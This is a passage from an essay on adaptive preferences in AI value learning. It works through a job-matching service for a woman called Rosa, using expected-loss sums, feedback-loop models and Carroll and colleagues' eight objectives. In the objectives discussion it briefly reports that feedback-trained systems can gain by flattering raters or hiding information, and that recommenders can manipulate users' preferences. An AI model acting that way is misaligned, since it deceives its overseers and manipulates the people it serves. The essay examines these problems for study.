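| Missed | 20 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 53% | 11% |
| Share of cleared preferences that are adaptive | 2% | 18% |

When adaptation is rare, more than half of the people flagged have genuine preferences, even though the test correctly clears 90 percent of the people who have not adapted. When adaptation is common, most flags are correct, but a person the test clears is much more likely to have adapted than when it is rare. Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Clark reviewed development studies and found only limited support for the idea that adaptation is widespread, and the proportion may differ from town to town.

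Whether the test is worth using depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose for now that the service acts against every preference the test flags, and that this helps everyone whose preference is adaptive. In the first column, compared with flagging nobody, the test cuts entrenching errors from 100 to 20 but adds 90 overriding errors. It therefore does more good than harm only if an entrenching error is more than 90/80, or about 1.1, times as bad as an overriding error. In the second column, the test prevents 400 entrenching errors and adds 50 overriding errors, so it is worth using if an entrenching error is more than an eighth as bad as an overriding error.

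A designer could also combine a process-based test with a content-based one. Suppose each test is as accurate as before, 100 people have adapted, and the tests' errors are independent. If the service flags only people who fail both tests, it catches 64 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9 others. If it flags anyone who fails either test, it catches 96 but wrongly flags 171. A designer who mainly fears overriding people might therefore require both failures, while one who mainly fears entrenching deprivation might accept either. In practice, the errors would not be fully independent. A woman who hides her history may also hide her present circumstances, and then both tests are likely to miss her.

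All these figures are based on the assumption that a given test is equally likely to detect everyone who has adapted. This makes a process-based test that relies on people's memories look better than it is, because such a test is most likely to miss those who have adapted most completely.

### Whether satisfying an adapted preference can be best

The calculation also assumed that acting against an adaptive preference helps the person who has it. Terlazzo gave a reason to doubt this in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), where "prudentially bad" means bad for the person herself. She drew on the idea of a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, which changes what a person cares about so much that she could not have judged it properly beforehand. Terlazzo argued that living under restricted options can transform people in the same way, so that getting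 what they now want can be better for them than getting what they would have wanted if things had gone differently.

This is quite plausible for Rosa, who after six years of sewing may have loyal customers, a skill she is proud of, and a day arranged around the work. The factory might have been better for her at twenty, when she could have built her life around it, and still be worse for her now. Terlazzo accepted that the same preference can be bad for a person to acquire but good for her to satisfy later, so she did not conclude that adaptive preferences are harmless.

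If Terlazzo is right, even a perfect test doesn't tell a service whom to override. Take the 80 people whom the test correctly flagged when 100 had adapted. If acting against their preferences would now make half of them worse off, the service helps 40 people and harms 40, and it also harms the 90 whom it flagged by mistake. An adviser who went only by these numbers would leave everyone alone. (A service can respond to a flag in gentler ways, which would change the sum.)

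The working standard makes this tension worse because it depends on what Rosa would choose after a year of wider options, and that year could transform her. By the end, she might be glad to work in the factory, even though she would lose things she cared about at the start. Terlazzo's argument gives no general reason to prefer her later judgment to her earlier one.

But her argument supports giving people what they choose only if restricted options have already transformed them. It doesn't cover a girl of fifteen in the same town who has not yet decided what she wants, or Rosa if she still half wants the job. It also gives nobody a reason to keep the factory closed to women, since opening it takes nothing away from Rosa. The political accounts that Terlazzo discussed in 2015 address changes like opening the factory, which a government can make without deciding whether any particular woman's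 preference is good for her. When a value learner decides what to send Rosa, it both serves the wants she has and helps determine which options she will see next.

### When the learner confirms its own estimate

Suppose both jobs are now open to Rosa and she still prefers the factory job by 2 units. The service lists both in the first week. With β at 1, she has a 12 percent chance of taking sewing anyway. If she does, the service raises its probability that she prefers sewing from 50 to 88 percent. It then stops listing the factory job, because it lists only jobs she is likely to take. She takes sewing for the next forty-nine weeks because the service offers nothing else.

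Among 1,000 women with Rosa's preferences, this would happen to about 119. If the service treats the later weeks as choices between two jobs, it soon becomes almost certain of something false. If it accounts for having listed only one job, its confidence stays at 88 percent, which is better justified, but it never corrects the error. Gabriel notes that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people encounter, and the service no longer offers these women the choice that would correct it.

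Real systems have the same circular structure. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which a system's recommendations affect people's behaviour, that behaviour becomes training data, and the new data affect the next recommendations. Over time, items that few people have seen stay obscure, and disadvantaged groups of users get worse and worse recommendations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the point to AI assistants, where a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. A bad pattern can develop even when the user and the system are both pursuing reasonable goals.

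The narrowing also appears in simulations based on real records. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At each step, a simulated person had a fixed probability of picking from a recommended list and otherwise chose independently. The researchers regularly retrained the recommendation system on what people had picked. Within any one run, the variety of things each person consumed fell over time, with every recommendation method they tried. When the researchers compared runs at the end, however, people who relied more on recommendations could appear to consume a wider variety.

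The result supports the loop less than it first appears to. How much people relied on recommendations mainly affected the level of variety and had little effect on how variety changed over the long term. When simulated people chose independently, 40 percent of the items they considered came from their own past favourites, so some of the narrowing may reflect how the researchers modelled habit. The simulation also tracks what people consume, and someone can hear fewer artists without losing interest in the rest.

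A person may also take the system's output as evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled people who estimate an unknown quantity partly from their own observations and partly from what a language model tells them, while the language model learns from the people. Nobody allows for the fact that the answer they receive already contains their own opinions, so everyone counts the same evidence again in each round. The group ends up confident of something false if

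(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

N is the number of people plus the one language model. λ₁ is the weight the language model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the language model's belief. A weight of 1 means the other's belief counts as much as one's own. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. With one person, the product of the two weights must exceed 1. If the service gave Rosa's signals a weight of 5, she would need to give its suggestions a weight of more than 0.2.

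Qiu and colleagues' model is about questions with a true answer, so it applies more directly to Rosa's beliefs about the job market than to what she wants. If the service lists only sewing, she may reasonably conclude that nobody else is hiring and stop asking about other work, and the service may infer from her silence that she isn't interested. Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in records of real conversations with GPT models. They found sudden and lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new versions came out, although variety sometimes rose over time. But a new version can also attract different users or uses, so the drops are suggestive evidence at best.

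The 1,000-person calculation leaves out the loop, which makes the two errors unequal. If a service wrongly pushes Rosa towards the factory, it will probably get evidence of the mistake, because she will ignore the listings or complain. If it wrongly sends her only sewing jobs, it gets a record of steady acceptance, which looks like success. The longer this goes on, the more likely she is to stop wanting the factory job, which would make the service's mistaken estimate correct. Terlazzo's argument may then apply to her too, and more sewing could be the best thing for her, even though her preference for it began with the service's error.

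## What the learner should do with a suspect preference

Suppose one of the tests flags Rosa's preference for sewing. The job service could respond in at least four ways. It could follow the preference and keep sending her sewing. It could ask her about it and act on her answer. It could list the factory job beside the sewing, with honest details of the pay and hours, and leave the choice to her. Or it could act against the preference, for example by hiding the sewing so that she applies to the factory. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that discourage the last response, but those rules don't settle which of the other three is best.

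### What each response costs

A designer could compare expected losses by multiplying the loss from each possible mistake by its probability. In this example, the loss is 10 for following an adaptive preference, 20 for overriding a genuine one, and 1 for the trouble of asking. These losses are invented. Rosa's answer misleads the service one time in five, whether her preference is adaptive or genuine. In the example of 1,000 users, 80 of the 170 people flagged had adapted, so the service puts the chance that her preference is adaptive at 47 percent.

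Follow: 0.47 × 10 = 4.7

Act against: 0.53 × 20 = 10.6

Ask: 1 + 0.2 × (4.7 + 10.6) ≈ 4.1

A service that asks can still make either mistake, but it makes each only a fifth as often, so asking is narrowly the best option. Under these assumptions, it is the best of the three whenever the chance of adaptation is between about 42 and 83 percent. Below that range the service should follow the preference without asking, and above it overriding her without asking has the best expected outcome.

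The weak point is the even error rate. People who have adapted tend to endorse what they want, so their answers will mislead the service much more often than other people's. Suppose instead that asking exposes only 30 percent of adaptive preferences and never makes a genuine one look adaptive. Its cost becomes

1 + 0.47 × 0.7 × 10 ≈ 4.3

This is still slightly less than the loss from following the preference. But of every 100 people flagged, 47 have adapted, and asking identifies only 14 of them. The other 33 say they are happy, and the service goes on sending them sewing. If Rosa says she is happy, the chance that she has adapted falls only from 47 to 38 percent, so the learner should not treat her answer as conclusive.

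The example also understates the harm of overriding, because it assumes that overriding an adaptive preference never hurts anyone. Terlazzo's argument about transformation suggests that it often would. If overriding hurt half of those with adaptive preferences as much as it hurts people with genuine ones, the harm from acting against a flagged preference would rise from 10.6 to 15.3.

### Offering without pressing

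An offer doesn't require the service to decide whether Rosa has adapted. If her preference is genuine, she ignores the factory listing and loses a few seconds. Suppose the listing costs 0.5 in attention, and a share r of the people who have adapted take the job and are better off for it. The expected loss is then

0.5 + 4.7 × (1 − r)

Offering is better than following if r is above about 11 percent, and better than the less reliable kind of asking if r is above about 19 percent. Nobody knows the true value of r for women like Rosa, though a randomised trial could estimate it.

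Offers also help people who never adapted. Of the 119 women whom the service wrongly classed after a single week as preferring sewing, about 105 would take the factory job the next time they saw it. A service that still lists the job occasionally can therefore correct most of these mistakes.

It is harder to say when an offer becomes pressure. Franklin and colleagues collect several proposals from research on behaviour change. Under one, an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Another is to avoid "sludge", which includes needless friction that discourages people from doing what is good for them. By these standards, a pop-up that returns every morning until Rosa applies is pressure, and a listing six taps deep barely counts as an offer. Under a third, advisers may guide people towards their own goals but not change those goals. This is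 little help here because Rosa may have lost the goal itself.

A job listing is not a real option if Rosa has no childcare or her family forbids the job, and it may get her into trouble if she shares her phone. The service could include information about childcare and let her choose what appears on the screen. Even then, she may not believe the job is open, so a refusal in the first week is weak evidence of what she wants.

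### Asking is also an influence

The cost of 1 for asking covers only the trouble of answering, but a question can also change what Rosa wants. As *Constructive Alignment* puts it, "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". In one of its examples, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same.

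If the service asked Rosa "Would you leave your children to work in a factory?", she might sincerely refuse a job she would have considered if it had been described differently, and then become more committed to that answer. A designer who expects to find adaptation could easily write questions that produce it.

Staying silent isn't neutral either, because a service that lists only sewing also affects what Rosa comes to want. It is better to ask in a way that steers her less. "What would a job need to offer before you'd consider it?" doesn't suggest that she has given anything up, and her answer might reveal that there is no bus or that her husband disapproves. *Constructive Alignment* treats the framing of questions and options as separate from the actions a system learns to take, because designers and institutions control the framing. Whoever wrote a loaded question would then be responsible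 for it.

### Eight objectives for a changing person

A service that deals with Rosa for years needs a policy for the whole period, and her preferences may change during it. Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a different reward function in each cognitive state, and they compare eight objectives that such a system could pursue.

| Objective | Whose reward function scores each step | Main weakness |
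|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Can favour changing her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Allows any influence that she comes to approve of |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still influence her |
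| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | A version that the designer picks as correct | Needs a normative choice |
| Unanimous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every version that the system could bring about | May permit only inaction |

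Some of these objectives resemble existing methods. Carroll and colleagues compare the first objective to recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, because clicks record what people want at the time. They compare the second to the usual training of language models on human feedback, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A system trained this way can gain by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. The myopic objective avoids long schemes, but it would still serve clickbait, which pleases people at first but later makes them distrust the site.

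Initial reward can entrench a suspect preference, although it looks like the safest choice because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would go on encouraging them even if he was about to question them. The problem is starker for Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one when the system starts learning his preferences, and he later recovers by chance, the best policy by his initial reward is to convert him again. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one. Likewise, a service that learned Rosa's values after she gave up would treat any new interest in the factory as a mistake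 to correct.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a gentler kind of lock-in, in which an assistant pulls people back towards its record of them. Leaving out the influence of friends and random drift, each step works like this:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

V is what the person values, M is the assistant's estimate of V, and E is the values that would best suit her surroundings. α is how strongly the assistant moves her values towards its estimate, w is how fast she learns from her surroundings, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate.

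Suppose Rosa and the assistant both start at 0 on the value of outside work, and the factory then opens and moves E to 1. With w at 0.1 and no assistant, Rosa gets halfway to 1 in about 7 steps. With an assistant and α at 0.3, getting halfway takes her about 11 steps if λ is 0.5, but about 90 if λ is 0.02. If the assistant never updates, she gets only a quarter of the way and stays there. These settings are invented, but they show why Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that adapt.

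The same equations can't distinguish learning from resignation, which is a problem for anyone worried about adaptive preferences. If the factory closed instead, E would move the other way, and Rosa would count as better off in the model once she stopped wanting the job. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claims, and they note that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary. Their model still supports the case against freezing an estimate.

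Optimizing for initial reward can also push people away from the preferences that reward is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that scores everything by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he wants to stop.

### Choosing which version of the person counts

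A privileged reward function avoids some of these results if the designer picks the right one. Most people would pick Bob's reward function from before the system influenced him. For Rosa, the designer might pick the one she had when she wanted the factory job, or the one she has now, after six years of gaining customers and skill. Carroll and colleagues point out that this choice is normative, because the model describes what each version of a person wants but doesn't rank the versions. The right pick doesn't guarantee a good result, since the poet's ambition may be the preference a designer would respect most.

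Averaging Bob's reward functions still requires someone to decide how much each one counts. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. If Bob's two reward functions are weighted equally over three steps, leaving him alone scores −135 and converting him scores 0. Leaving him alone scores higher only if the natural Bob gets more than about 65 percent of the weight. Someone must also decide whether a Bob who will exist only if the system creates him should get any weight.

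Other designers make the normative choice openly. *Position* argues for a floor that no one's preferences can override. The system's objective would be competence, and it would have to be factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, systems could adapt to different people's values. The floor would stop a service from lying to Rosa about who is hiring. But a service could meet these requirements and still send her only sewing work, so the floor would also need a requirement about opportunity to help her.

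Unanimous improvement is meant to avoid picking one version of the person. The system may do something only if every version rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it looks for one where no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest. For Bob, only inaction passes. Diana, who welcomes her trainer's nudges once she has energy, stays on the couch because the tired Diana objects.

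Suppose a weekly factory listing was worth 5 to Rosa when she still wanted the job, and is worth −1 to her now that she has given up, because it clutters her screen. The −1 is enough to rule out the listing, even though it is small. If the listing didn't bother her, it would score 0 and pass, which is a reason to make offers easy to ignore.

The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means listing sewing as before, the −1 keeps the service as it was. If it means having no service at all, both versions of Rosa may prefer a sewing-only service to none, so the rule would accept the policy that worried us. It would accept a mixed list too, without choosing between the two. The rule can also miss wants that are gone for good, because Carroll and colleagues count only versions of a person that the system could bring about. If nothing the service does could revive Rosa's old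 ambition, the rule leaves out the version of her who had it. A designer could add her, but requiring another version to agree can only make unanimity harder to reach.

Despite these results, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Conditions for acceptable influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will influence what people want and proposes five conditions on that influence. A system should not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values against one another. The person should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back. The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. The less certain the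 system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve or widen her future options.

The first two conditions work badly for Rosa. If she has adapted completely, her wants and values may not conflict at all, and a factory listing could create the conflict that the system is supposed to limit under the first condition. The second condition relies on her later judgement, which a successful influence may also have changed.

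The limit on influence depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that a tutoring system might use a human tutor as its baseline, since education is expected to change people's preferences. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination. If the factory's hiring policy changed what Rosa wants, a strict limit on influence would prevent any system from undoing that change.

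The condition on beliefs is easier to defend. The service should tell Rosa the factory's real wages and that it now hires women, whichever test her preference passes or fails. The last condition fits her case best, because a 47 percent chance that her preference is adaptive is close to even. It supports listing both jobs rather than hiding either. It also restrains a service that has become sure of her preference only because it stopped showing her alternatives, provided the service recognises that its confidence is unjustified.

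Rosa's views about how her preferences should form could add a personal limit to these general ones, if the service had recorded those views before she gave up. But Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about how preferences form should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. A passing remark from six years ago would justify asking her a question or showing her a listing, but not hiding the work she now loves.

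### Using one test for the question and the other for the stakes

The expected-loss example assigned the same loss of 10 to following any adaptive preference, but the actual loss varies widely. The woman who loves lentils may lose almost nothing if a service keeps recommending them, while someone who has come to accept hunger may lose her health. Of the two tests, only the content-based one can measure this difference.

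The learner could therefore use the process-based test, with its evidence about how a preference formed, to help estimate the probability that the preference is adaptive. It could use the content-based test, with its list of goods, to set the loss from following the preference if it is adaptive. The table uses the same 47 percent chance and the same loss of 20 for overriding a genuine preference. It is also based on the assumptions that asking exposes 30 percent of adaptive preferences and that an offer benefits a quarter of the people who have adapted.

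| Cost of following an adaptive preference | Follow | Ask | Offer | Act against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lentils) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 10.6 |
| 10 (Rosa) | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| 40 (severe harm) | 18.8 | 14.2 | 14.6 | 10.6 |

When the stakes are lowest, the service should leave people alone. This answers the objection that a process-based test would make it question everyone about trivial tastes. For Rosa, offering comes out slightly ahead of asking, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the invented figures. The service could both offer and ask, and still keep the sewing on the page.

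The bottom row is disturbing because the service's best response there is to override people without asking. That happens only because the loss from a wrongful override stays at 20 while everything else grows. When the stakes are high for someone who has adapted, they are usually high for someone who hasn't. Forcing food on a person fasting for her faith is much worse than hiding a recipe she likes. If the loss from a wrongful override also quadrupled, to 80, the loss from acting against the preference would be 42.4, making it the worst response again.

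A designer could also rule out some trade-offs. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes measuring economic value by how far it gives people lasting capabilities to flourish, with minimum levels that gains elsewhere can't offset. Ruan treats agency as both valuable in itself and a condition on how decisions are made. People must have real options, understand the consequences, and be able to refuse, leave, or change their aims. On this view, a service could not hide Rosa's sewing for the sake of a better stove, because hiding it takes away her ability to refuse. But a minimum for health and a minimum for agency can conflict when someone declines food or treatment, and somebody then has to decide which takes priority.

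The order of the tests still matters if the second runs only after the first flags someone. Starting with the process-based test would miss Jayamma, and starting with the list would miss the doctor who gave up on surgery. A broader trigger would be any sign that an important option was closed when the preference formed, such as a hiring record or a discriminatory pay scale. That would include both women without requiring proof that they once wanted the option. It would also flag many people with genuine preferences, so the 47 percent would probably fall, and following or offering would look better than asking.

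A list that omits a good sets the stakes at zero for anyone who has lost that good. Parents who no longer mind that a school has dropped their language, for example, would never get a question or an offer. The service could guard against this by setting minimum stakes for every flagged preference, high enough to justify an occasional offer. Mistakes in the list would then affect how much effort the service spends on someone, but that person would still choose between the options.
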